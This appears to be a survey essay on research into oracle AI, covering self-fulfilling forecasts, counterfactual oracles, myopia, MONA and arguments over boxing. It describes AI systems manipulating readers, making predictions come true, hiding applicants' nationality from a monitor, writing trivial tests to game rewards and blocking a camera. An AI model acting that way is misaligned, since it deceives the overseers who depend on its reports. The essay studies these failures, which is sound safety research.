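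Repeated use can have the same effect without any simulation. If people keep asking the same question, and the machine learns its previous answer each time, its answers can move step by step towards one that confirms itself. Two machines that have no information about themselves could move towards such an answer together by reading each other's forecasts.

A reader described how bad the resulting prediction could be. Suppose the machine believes that the metal box on the desk, which is in fact the machine itself, makes self-fulfilling predictions that maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The machine calculates that the box would give the lowest probability that would prove correct, because frightened people would switch to paper and need more paperclips. The machine gives the same answer because the box's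 prediction would come true. The machine was not designed to increase the number of paperclips, but its false belief about the box has become true.

Maxwell suggested asking a predictor what would happen if people ignored it and any other powerful predictor. To decide what to do, people could then ask what would follow from a particular action. He gave the prize to a participant called Bunthut and added $10 in interest for being late.

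### Many oracles fit the same data

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) calls an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. These effects can be causal, as when a forecast starts a bank run, or acausal, as when an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles will choose. An oracle might consider one kind and ignore the other, but it is consequence-blind only if it ignores both.

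All four kinds can fit historical records equally well, so training on those records gives engineers no direct way to pick the one they want.

Two oracles that are equally honest in training can behave differently afterwards. Suppose publishing a forecast of 80% would make an event 80% likely, and publishing 30% would make it 30% likely. An oracle that maximises its expected score would publish 80%, because the expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that only reports its estimate of the probability does not favour either forecast. There is some reason to expect training to produce the second kind, because both have to estimate probabilities and the first needs a further calculation that never helps in training. The second kind is less dangerous, but we still can't tell which forecast it would publish.

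A common remedy is to have the oracle predict an imaginary world in which its answer has no influence. This doesn't help if the oracle still selects answers for their effects on the real world. Someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is imaginary, but may still give the answer that will impress his friends. An oracle would be safer if it had no information that people would read its answers. But engineers would have to remove that information without damaging the rest of the model, and the oracle might infer it again from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

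The choice of imaginary world matters too:

| World the oracle predicts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| This answer stays hidden | People may rephrase the question and ask again, so related answers still affect the outcome |
| This oracle doesn't exist | People who want an answer have a reason to build another oracle |
| Nobody can build any oracle | The world may be too unlike ours, and no real event can provide the training data |
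| A simpler oracle answers instead | The prediction depends on what the simpler oracle says |

Engineers know how to train the first kind of predictor, by random erasure, but it is less safe than one that predicts a world where oracles are impossible. That world might still produce useful safety research, because people could do the research themselves. But it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI, since nobody there could build it. A commenter proposed predicting a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, and the world would differ less from ours. Engineers would still need training data from such a world.

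Armstrong's toy problem used something close to the last kind, because an erasure replaced the published number with 0. The choice of replacement can change the answer considerably. For the company that earns 6 when nobody publishes a forecast, a published 0 leads to a profit of 4.2 and a published 5 leads to 7.2. An oracle trained on either replacement would accurately predict the profit under that replacement, but people would need to know which one was used to interpret its answer.

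### Careful conditions and Scientist AI

Another way to specify an imaginary world is to describe it to a language model and let the model continue the text. "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) develops this idea. Hubinger and Kate Woolverton wrote it with three colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what someone would observe under given conditions, such as the text of a research paper from a world where safety research has gone well.

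Their main worry is that the model will predict text by an AI, possibly a hostile one, as in cousin_it's messages from the future. Asking for better work makes this more likely. Suppose AIs write 10% of the papers in the imagined world. One AI paper in ten is brilliant enough to meet the request, but only one human paper in a thousand is. Among papers that qualify, AIs wrote

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 92%.

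People can reduce this share by describing a world with less advanced AI and by asking for work that a human could plausibly have done. That gives up some of the benefit of a very capable predictor, much as the best entries in Armstrong's contest did. The model also has to treat the description as true. If there is good evidence that the paper comes from a world full of AIs, a false date at the top may not change the model's prediction.

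"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a different kind of predictor called Scientist AI. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it. One part of the system would propose theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. If a theory with a 70% probability implies a 1% risk of harm, and another with a 30% probability implies a 20% risk, the system would estimate the risk at 0.7% + 6% = 6.7%.

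The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to imitate. Given the data and the initial probabilities of the theories, each question has one correct answer, so an ideal system could not choose answers for their effects. A trained network would only approximate that ideal, and networks with different goals might approximate it equally well on the training data. If a question is about a world that will react to the answer, it may also no longer have one correct answer, because several could be self-confirming. Questions would therefore still have to specify a world that doesn't contain the answer.

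The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not report tests of a complete Scientist AI. One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that would estimate the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and block the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would estimate how much harm an action would cause if taken, so it wouldn't have to predict how its estimate affects whether the action goes ahead. But nobody observes the result of a blocked action. A guardrail that learned only from the actions it allowed could greatly overestimate the risk of the others, and would have no data to correct the error.

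## Myopia as a property of trained systems

Armstrong required an oracle to run for one episode at a time, and Cohen and his co-authors defined BoMAI as an agent that ignores later episodes. Engineers can calculate rewards for each episode separately, but this does not guarantee that the trained model will be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the current episode. A myopic model may still exploit its answer's effects within the current episode, so myopia is a weaker safeguard than disregarding all the effects of a prediction.

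*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes what an oracle might do without myopia. An oracle maximizing total accuracy would try to attract a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimizing total error would discourage people from asking anything. Erasures don't remove either incentive. Suppose that distorting a forecast by 2 adds 4 to the squared error if the answer is erased. If people read the answer, the distortion leads them to spend their next 100 questions on an easier subject, where the squared error is 10 lower on average. With a 1% erasure rate, the distortion adds 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the expected total error and removes 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 9.9.

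An oracle might also choose answers that make its earlier forecasts come true. If it forecast in March that a company would fail by June, and someone asks about the company in April, it could give an answer that helps cause the failure.

All these oracles could have a perfect record on historical data, in which no answer affected a later question. One of the post's writers thought that training on such data would probably produce a myopic oracle anyway, but conceded that nothing in the training favours myopia and that nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it.

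### Partial agency

In September 2019, Demski's *Partial Agency* described myopia as one kind of partial agency. A partial agent pursues its goal through some channels of influence and ignores others. Demski's examples include an agent that ignores the distant future, one that leaves its off switch alone, and a learner that fits its beliefs to the world without also changing the world to match them.

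The game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, illustrates what such an agent gives up. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In the usual equilibrium, each goes straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1. If one driver raised this to 11% and her opponent knew, he would do best to always swerve, and she would average 0.11. Training that scores each game separately would not reward this change, because the benefit comes from how her opponent adapts.

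Supervised learning does not account for a similar channel, through which one answer affects later questions. Suppose a manipulative answer to Monday's question makes Tuesday's question easier, adding 1 to Monday's loss but taking 10 off Tuesday's. After Monday's question, gradient descent weakens the patterns that produced the manipulative answer, because they raised the loss. After Tuesday's, it strengthens the patterns that helped answer the easier question, which may not be the ones that made it easier. Manipulation can last if the same patterns do both. Demski thought this was fragile, since other parts of the network can be strengthened by Tuesday's question without having raised Monday's loss.

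He made the same argument about predictors that weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis starts with 99% of the weight and an honest one starts with 1%. Both predict the easy questions equally well, but in each round the manipulative hypothesis assigns the correct answer to the harder question a probability of 0.5, and the honest one assigns it 0.8. The odds favoring the honest hypothesis grow by a factor of 1.6 per round, so it has more weight after ten rounds. By then the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to control the published forecast.

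Demski had assumed that agents would tend to use every channel available, and that attempts to engineer partial agents would fail. He came to suspect that learning produces partial agency by default, because learning requires doing similar things repeatedly and getting feedback each time. He doubted that designers could get partial agency by carefully balancing a full optimiser's incentives, an approach close to how Armstrong's work on indifference began.

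Hubinger was less confident, pointing out in the comments that a model which pursues its goal through every channel might be simpler than one that ignores some of them, so training might find it first. Demski replied that a theory could still describe the long run, after manipulators have lost, even if they are common at the start. That is less comforting for an oracle, since people would be reading its answers in the meantime. Demski also said his argument doesn't rule out learned optimisers. A single coherent planner inside a network might both create the easy question and benefit from it, leaving little for other parts to exploit.

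### Which training methods favour foresight

Earlier that month, commenters on Dai's post about counterfactual oracles had discussed the same problem. Ofer described a training method that looks episodic but isn't. After each episode, the method scrambles the model's parameters if the model failed and leaves them unchanged if it succeeded. Over many episodes, this selects for models that keep succeeding, including any that use one episode to make later ones easier.

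Suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes and a model that steers people towards easier questions succeeds in 99%. The honest model lasts 10 episodes on average, and the manipulative one lasts 100. If scrambling is equally likely to produce either one, the manipulative model will be in use about 91% of the time.

Dai found it hard to see how anyone could recognise such a method in advance, because each decision to scramble depends only on the episode that just ended. Christiano had no mechanical test, so he asked which models training would select. Ofer's method clearly selects models that succeed in future episodes, since no others survive for long. Christiano added that most training methods in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each episode.

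Ofer soon agreed that his reasoning doesn't apply to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate successful models. In November he withdrew that claim too, crediting Demski with showing him the mistake.

Hubinger distinguished two ways a far-sighted model could arise. The training method might reward performance across episodes, as can happen with methods such as population-based training, which compare the results of several models and copy the winners. He classed this as a failure of outer alignment. Ordinary training might also produce a far-sighted model because such models are easier to find, which he thought quite plausible and classed as a failure of inner alignment.

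Dai questioned it. A far-sighted model probably has some parameter that controls how much it cares about the future, he argued, and gradient descent could keep reducing that parameter. A simple case makes the argument exact. Let w be the weight that an oracle gives to its loss on the next question. Distorting the current answer by d adds d² to the current loss and takes 2d off the next one. The oracle therefore minimises

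d² − 2wd,

and chooses d = w. Its loss on the current question is then w², which has slope 2w, so gradient descent pushes w towards 0.

The argument works only if the training questions let the oracle influence later questions. If they don't, the oracle chooses d = 0 whatever w is, and gradient descent does not change w. Random erasures help because a far-sighted oracle will distort the scored answers along with the others, and training will penalise the distortion.

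Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning already trains agents to care about later steps within an episode, usually with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. In the real world, where one episode affects the next, an agent might naturally apply the same discount to rewards in later episodes. With a discount of 0.99 per step, it would value a reward 50 steps ahead at about 60% of an immediate one, whether or not an episode ended in between. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning has no steps within its episode, so it has no need to learn a discount. This seems a good reply for an oracle trained from scratch, but a weaker one for an oracle built on a model that has already learned to plan over many steps.

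### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested these ideas in very small environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The incentive is hidden if the system could score better by causing such a change but training doesn't lead it to do so. They wanted to know which training methods reveal the incentive.

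In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no randomness on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number every time adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the second number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25. A myopic model should still predict 0, because predicting more than 0.5 always increases the expected error on the current step.

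The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move. But an agent that always defects earns −½ per move, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to give future rewards no weight, so it passes the test if it learns to defect.

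Models trained with ordinary gradient-based methods passed both tests almost every time. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The copies are ranked only by their results on the interval's last step. With large populations and short intervals, the models often failed, even though the performance measure was unchanged.

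The agents failed even when each interval was a single step, so training could not compare results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on its last move too, so cooperators tend to score better. Suppose one agent in a population of five cooperators switches to defection. It earns ½, and training copies it over another agent. Each defector then faces its own earlier defection and earns −½, less than the 0 that cooperators earn, so cooperators start to replace the defectors.

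A learning algorithm can make the same mistake without any population. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time, at a rate of roughly 80–90% in the runs plotted, although it too gave future rewards no weight. This happened only when the experimenters started it from favourable conditions; otherwise it always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when they extended some runs to 50,000 steps.

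One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a model that gives up reward to improve its next situation helps a rival instead. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten models and intervals of one step. Context swapping also fixed the same problem in Q-learning.

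The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By design, showing people an article increased their interest in that subject and affected how often they returned. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only the stronger models seem to have exploited the effect. Context swapping didn't help, probably because the copies of the user population drifted apart and each then needed different recommendations.

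These environments were designed to include opportunities for influence, so the experiments can't show how often real systems would find one. They do weaken Demski's doubts about evolutionary methods, at least for populations like these. They also show how engineers could accidentally remove an oracle's myopia. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an oracle correctly, uses them all for three months, and keeps the one with the lowest average error. This selection would favour a version that had led its users to ask easier questions, even though every training step had treated the questions separately.

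### Designs that depend on myopia

Hubinger made myopia an explicit requirement in "AI safety via market making" (June 2020). One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing the relevant arguments, and another searches for the argument that will change the prediction most. Suppose the first model predicts a 60% chance that an engineer will approve a bridge design. The second model points out a possible weakness in the steel, and the prediction falls to 20%. It then offers a good reply to that objection, and the prediction rises to 70%. When no further argument changes the prediction, it should reflect every useful argument from either side. The name comes from markets, where traders profit by finding information that will move a price.

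The predictor has to optimize each prediction only for its own accuracy. If it also optimized for the accuracy of later predictions, it could misstate early ones so that the other model would search for different arguments, perhaps ones that make the engineer's opinion easier to predict.

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), which Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed in 2021, tries to block influence on people more directly. An agent using it chooses as if its decision couldn't affect any other agent. It would see no point in deceiving people, because it wouldn't expect its words to change their beliefs. An LCDT oracle forecasting a bank's share price would assume that its forecast couldn't affect traders, so it would see no way to start a run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers this equivalent, for an oracle, to blindness to the consequences of a prediction. LCDT therefore goes further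 than myopia, which leaves the oracle free to influence traders within the episode.

But LCDT requires the system to identify which parts of the world are agents. If the system classified a trading program as ordinary machinery, it could still plan to manipulate the program. LCDT also gives the system a false model of cause and effect, so the system could perform badly on tasks where people's reactions matter, such as choosing the explanation a student will understand best. Designers would still need a way to train a system to reason like this.

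A myopic model may also cooperate with other versions of itself. *Open Problems in Myopia* considers an agent that asks whether it would exist if it didn't defer to earlier versions. If it concludes that agents that habitually defer are more likely to be deployed, it may defer, much as someone who reasons about policies may pay in counterfactual mugging. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that acausal reasoning can similarly undo an oracle's myopia, especially if people ask further questions before the current one resolves. The oracle might give a slightly worse answer now because doing so would indicate that its copies are helping it too.

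Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in "Arguments against myopic training" (July 2020). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes his concern as the risk that a model will learn to optimise by itself while it runs, whatever horizon its training used. A model might also acquire something like a character and pursue aims that its rewards never encouraged. Language models already illustrate part of this, since they learn to predict one word at a time yet write paragraphs whose sentences lead to a conclusion.

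It is also unclear how useful myopic training is when the supervisor looks ahead. If a chess coach rewards every move by how much it improves the chances of winning, a student who cares only about the next reward will still learn to win. The student's long-term strategy comes from the coach. This can be an advantage if the coach understands the strategy, and *MONA* bases its reply on this point.

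### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed it for agents that take several steps to finish a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything good that follows it, including rewards the agent obtains by deceiving its supervisors. MONA instead chooses each action to maximise

r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is a supervisor's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The supervisor must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent therefore gains nothing from a step whose benefits depend on a trick the supervisor doesn't foresee.

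MONA is a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps combine to earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Supervisors may find nothing wrong with any single step. In the experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same supervision, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning counted later rewards towards earlier steps, while MONA did not.

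In the coding experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests withheld by the experimenters. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests.

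The loan experiment was designed to reward decisions based on nationality. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

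The ordinarily trained model learned to hide applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asked to borrow $5,000. The summary described her debt as very low compared with her income. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Penalties from the monitor were almost zero for both methods, but changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score, so its decisions depended on nationality. MONA's score didn't change, and was about as high as a model that ignores nationality can score.

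The monitor itself had little effect. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed its score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, probably because Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The last environment is a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box and stops. The experimenters also varied how far ahead the agent was trained to look and how good the supervisor's judgement was. With noisier judgement, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it did so without blocking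 the camera.

Agents trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that their supervisors can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A supervisor judging it in advance would have rated it poorly, so MONA would probably not have found it. The coding result is more encouraging, because most of the reward lost there was for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

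They also proved two results about the method's limits. MONA finds the best policy for the original reward if the supervisor's judgement equals the rewards an ideal player would go on to collect. It does at least as well as an imperfect expert if the judgement equals the rewards that expert would go on to collect. The first result partly supports the doubt about myopic training, because a supervisor who perfectly predicted a flawed reward would teach the agent to exploit the flaw.

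An experiment with the loan task confirmed a related danger by basing each summary's approval score on the output of a frozen copy of the decision-making model, instead of on a direct judgment of the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to that signal. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without using the plan's actual results, which a counterfactual oracle's scorer does use.

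Looking further ahead doesn't always make an agent behave more far-sightedly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path with the best total reward, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, a myopic agent could happen to carry out the first part of a long trick because that part also earns an immediate reward. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such tricks.

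In another experiment, two agents competed in a series of auctions. They would have done best over the whole series by taking turns to win at very low prices. Some tried to signal their limits through their opening bids, for example by bidding 0.0001 for one kind of limit and 0.01 for another. But even with ordinary training, they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The experimenters blamed the difficulty of training two agents at once. Training therefore won't necessarily produce a profitable long-term strategy, even when it rewards one and the agents have started to try it.

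MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. It also has an incentive to make a supervisor overrate its actions. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough that a supervisor can judge it and that one bad step can't do unacceptable harm. An oracle's whole answer is one step, so MONA would not stop it from winning approval with a persuasive but harmful answer.

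## What the revival conceded to earlier critics and what it answered

Armstrong granted the best-known objection to boxing, that a clever enough AI would talk its way out, and built his model on it. He chose to "assume the worst about the potential power of the Oracle". He called this an "omnipotence test", because a design that passes should stay safe however capable the AI becomes.

He also accepted that his designs make an oracle safer at the expense of its usefulness. People can no longer ask whatever they like, he wrote in *Contest*, and "certainly can't have long discussions to clarify terms". A driver who dislikes a route on Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, can change the settings and look again, but someone who words a question badly for a counterfactual oracle has to start again in a new episode. Armstrong added that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers,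 since it describes a world in which they never saw it.

In return, he could separate the incentive to be accurate from the incentive to persuade, which readers of Karnofsky's 2012 essay had treated as the same. If the oracle maximizes only its score for a single episode, and its answer can't affect the outcome used to score it, it has no incentive to persuade people, even if it could persuade anyone.

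The designers had less to say about the other objections:

| Earlier objection | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can persuade people | Granted as a premise, then answered by removing the motive | The oracle must care about only one episode, and no one else may reward it |
| An oracle can shape events to make itself right | Answered by the counterfactual design; granted but limited by the low-bandwidth one | Counterfactual forecasts don't describe the world in which people read them |
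| The search for answers is itself dangerous | Left alone in Armstrong's paper; granted by Hubinger | Nobody could guarantee what goal a trained oracle would have |
| People will misuse an oracle or trust it too much | Dependence granted in a footnote; misuse left alone | The operator still decides what to ask and what to do with the answer |
| Less restricted AI will win | Loss of usefulness granted by Armstrong; competition answered by Byrnes, on the assumption that safe oracles exist | Countries and companies would have to agree not to build agents |

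### Persuasion and self-confirming forecasts

The low-bandwidth design needs an estimate of how long a dangerous message would be, and Armstrong conceded that this was "not clear". The message could be very short if the box has a flaw the oracle can exploit, or very long if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each hold a veto. If a message had an independent 50% chance of persuading each of ten such people, it would persuade all of them about once in a thousand attempts. But colleagues share beliefs and training, so an argument that persuades one is more likely to persuade the rest.

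The counterfactual design doesn't depend on this estimate. Armstrong thought it might even help with ordinary software, such as news aggregators that reinforce their readers' opinions. He described these as very weak manipulative oracles and suggested that the design could make them more impartial, though he didn't work out how.

He was just as direct about forecasts that come true because people believe them, and in *Contest* he calls the low-bandwidth oracle's answer "a self-confirming prediction". An experiment in Armstrong's 2017 draft shows why this could matter. A small neural network sees a random list of 14 companies, drawn from the 26 in his other simulation, and has to name the most profitable. In one version, naming a company raises its profit by 10 if it is in an odd-numbered place in the alphabet (A, C, E and so on) and lowers it by 10 otherwise.

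Suppose the list includes company B, with an average profit of 22, and company C, with 21, and the rest are far behind. Each profit also varies at random, so if naming a company had no effect, B would be the right answer about three times in four. But naming B cuts its profit to about 12, so C beats it. Naming C raises C's profit to about 31, so C almost certainly comes first. An oracle that names C therefore has a better record than an honest forecaster could achieve, even though C would usually have come second if nobody had named it. People who judged the oracle only by its accuracy would prefer the version that changes the result.

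### The search, the operator and the reader

In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that an AI which only recommends plans needs much the same search as one that carries them out. *Tools want to become agents* takes this further. Suppose a hospital asks a powerful AI for the best plan to shorten its waiting lists, using only resources the hospital controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better than any of the staff at scheduling operations. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge of scheduling, and the AI could recommend this without deceiving anyone.

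Armstrong's paper specifies how an oracle is rewarded for its answer but not how it finds that answer. This deals with part of the objection, since an oracle searching for what would be most accurate if erased gains nothing from plans that depend on people reading the answer. With the low-bandwidth design, people can also leave "put the AI in charge" off the list of possible answers. But if training has produced an oracle with another goal, its search will serve that goal instead, a risk that Hubinger acknowledged in his entry to *Contest*.

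In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had raised a different worry, about people using powers that no human could have invented for merely human strategies. He wrote that the thought "doesn't fill me with easy confidence". He also asked whether an oracle would think about the consequences of answering, and whether it would care enough about them to warn the person who asked.

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to warn people about the effects of its answer, because its safety comes from ignoring what happens once they read it. If an honest forecast of a bank's share price would start a run, the oracle would still give it. People could ask a separate question about the likely effects of publishing the forecast, but they would have to think of that themselves. Armstrong's designs remove the incentive to manipulate readers, but they also remove an incentive to protect them and don't replace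 it.

Armstrong acknowledges that people might rely on an oracle too heavily. In a footnote, he imagines economic advice so good that humanity comes to depend on it, which would let the oracle demand more influence. An oracle that optimizes for only one episode would have no reason to do this, but the dependence would still be dangerous if the oracle failed or its owner became greedy.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. He compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation until they can no longer find their own way. None of the precautions for counterfactual oracles prevents this, and a long run of accurate answers would probably make it worse.

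### Engineering cleverness

In the discussion of Trazzi's critique, Turner objected to the general approach. He wrote that these schemes depend on winning "a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. If an oracle's search over consequences is as dangerous by default as that of an AI acting freely, every part of the design must work for people to be safe. Turner thought people would probably forget some unusual case or be unable to see it at all.

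Dai replied that this seemed to describe AI safety as a whole, and asked what didn't fit the description. A designer of cooperative agents must also worry about mistakes that a very capable AI could exploit, so the complaint isn't specific to oracles.

Turner answered that some proposals make the AI less likely to work against people in the first place. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to learn what a person wants by working with them. He didn't think it would succeed in general as formulated, but it at least made cooperation part of the mathematics. He wanted Armstrong to analyze why manipulation happens and give principled reasons to think that the design removes the cause.

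Dai argued that an oracle manipulates people because it can learn that manipulation earns a high reward, and that hiding its answers in the episodes it learns from prevents this.

Turner wasn't satisfied, because he thought Dai had merely observed that manipulation is rewarded and then assumed a scorer that nobody could manipulate. He also asked why people expected to be able to shut down a powerful machine after giving it time to think and train. He would have been more comfortable with an oracle whose goal was to answer questions without becoming better able to answer them. Dai agreed that it might be hard to limit an oracle's goal to the current question, and said the discussion had made him doubt some of the contest ideas.

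Armstrong's derivation seems to meet more of Turner's standard than Turner allowed. It identifies a cause of manipulation, the reward's dependence on how readers respond, and removes it instead of trying to block each manipulative message. But for the scorer, the design relies on equipment being too simple or too well protected to attack. BoMAI combines both approaches, since its short episodes remove a motive but its safety still depends on a room without leaks.

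Work on predictors that ignore their own influence comes closer to what Turner wanted, because they would have no reason to attack the scorer either. But it replaces the engineering problem with the problem of training a system to ignore its own influence.

### Whether restricted oracles would lose to agents

Even a perfectly safe oracle won't help much if everyone uses another kind of AI. Earlier critics had predicted that people would, and Gwern made the most detailed argument for this. He claims that AIs able to act will be more intelligent and more commercially successful than AIs that only advise.

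The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. Suppose an AI spends an hour preparing a recommendation and a person spends an hour checking it. Making the AI 100 times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 60.6. Removing the person then cuts it to 0.6 minutes, about 100 times faster again. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never more than double its speed without removing them.

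People may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 teams were increasingly winning because humans on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone who reviews an AI's advice on hospital policy may be slower and less knowledgeable than the AI but still be the only one who notices that it has pursued the wrong aim.

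Gwern argues that agents should be more intelligent than tools because learning itself involves choices. Researchers learn more from the same number of people when a medical trial can stop once the result is clear, or send more patients to the treatments that are hardest to compare. A system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think should outperform one that can't. He adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except give advice and, with enough experience, will know when that is best.

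The proof compares the systems' performance, not their safety. It is also weaker against oracles than it first appears, because many of the choices Gwern lists happen inside the computer. An oracle can choose which part of an image to examine, or how long to work on a question, and still affect the world only through its answer. But it can't run its own experiments, and a counterfactual oracle learns from very few of its answers. One reply to Gwern, which used GPT-3.5 as its example, was that tools and agents would specialise more than compete, with most of the intelligence coming from large models trained to predict fixed data. That doesn't rule out building agents on top of such models.

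Byrnes challenged the commercial argument in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, published on 7 August 2019, the same day as his revised oracle proposal. He assumed that researchers had already learned to make capable, honest oracles and asked whether competition would make the work pointless. He thought it wouldn't, because people who needed something more powerful could ask the oracle how to build a better oracle, or even a safe agent.

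He also argued that this problem isn't unique to oracles. An agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that doesn't, so someone will always be tempted to build the less careful version. Society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and a world with oracles would already have much of what people want from advanced AI, including new technology and help with difficult decisions.

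Building only oracles might even make agreement easier. A rogue employee might need to change only a little code to stop a company's agent from asking permission before it acts. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though Byrnes wasn't sure how much. An inspector could also check a simple rule, such as that advanced AIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", more easily than a limit on an agent's influence.

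Readers found weaknesses in the rule. A person can be responsible for every decision on paper but have little influence in practice. If an official approves 500 recommendations a day, the AI is effectively making the decisions, even though it only displays output on a screen. It is also hard to decide which systems the rule covers. A company that has steadily improved a narrow system will insist that the next upgrade is still narrow, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Byrnes admitted that if both agreements were impossible, it would hardly matter which was easier to reach.

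One participant suggested controlling computer chips instead, because only a few factories make them and large collections of them use a lot of electricity. But restricting chips could leave computing power unused, and AI could then advance very suddenly once someone got access to it.

Byrnes sounded much less hopeful in *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020). He calls a design unfixably unsafe if making it safe would require developing a different kind of AI, or if no safer kind exists. His example is a system that tries to do what its overseer wants, but whose understanding of what the overseer wants changes dangerously as it learns more about people. Boxing might control such a system, but perhaps "only by limiting the system's capability". People would then know how to build the unboxed version and would still have to agree not to build it.

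He thought agreement would be hopeless if the code were public and ran on ordinary hardware, the evidence of danger were complicated, nobody could test a proposed fix without taking a serious risk, and a safer design were years away. Some people would go ahead because they saw AI as the only way to stop climate change. Even a careful altruist might try a design that would probably fail rather than let somebody else try a worse one.

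A reader hoped for something like the ban on human cloning. Byrnes replied that cloning offers little except a chance to impress one's friends, whereas a working AI would bring money, power and respect. He concluded that researchers should identify unsafe designs early enough to choose a different path. In a note added to his defence of oracles in 2022, he wrote that it contained errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

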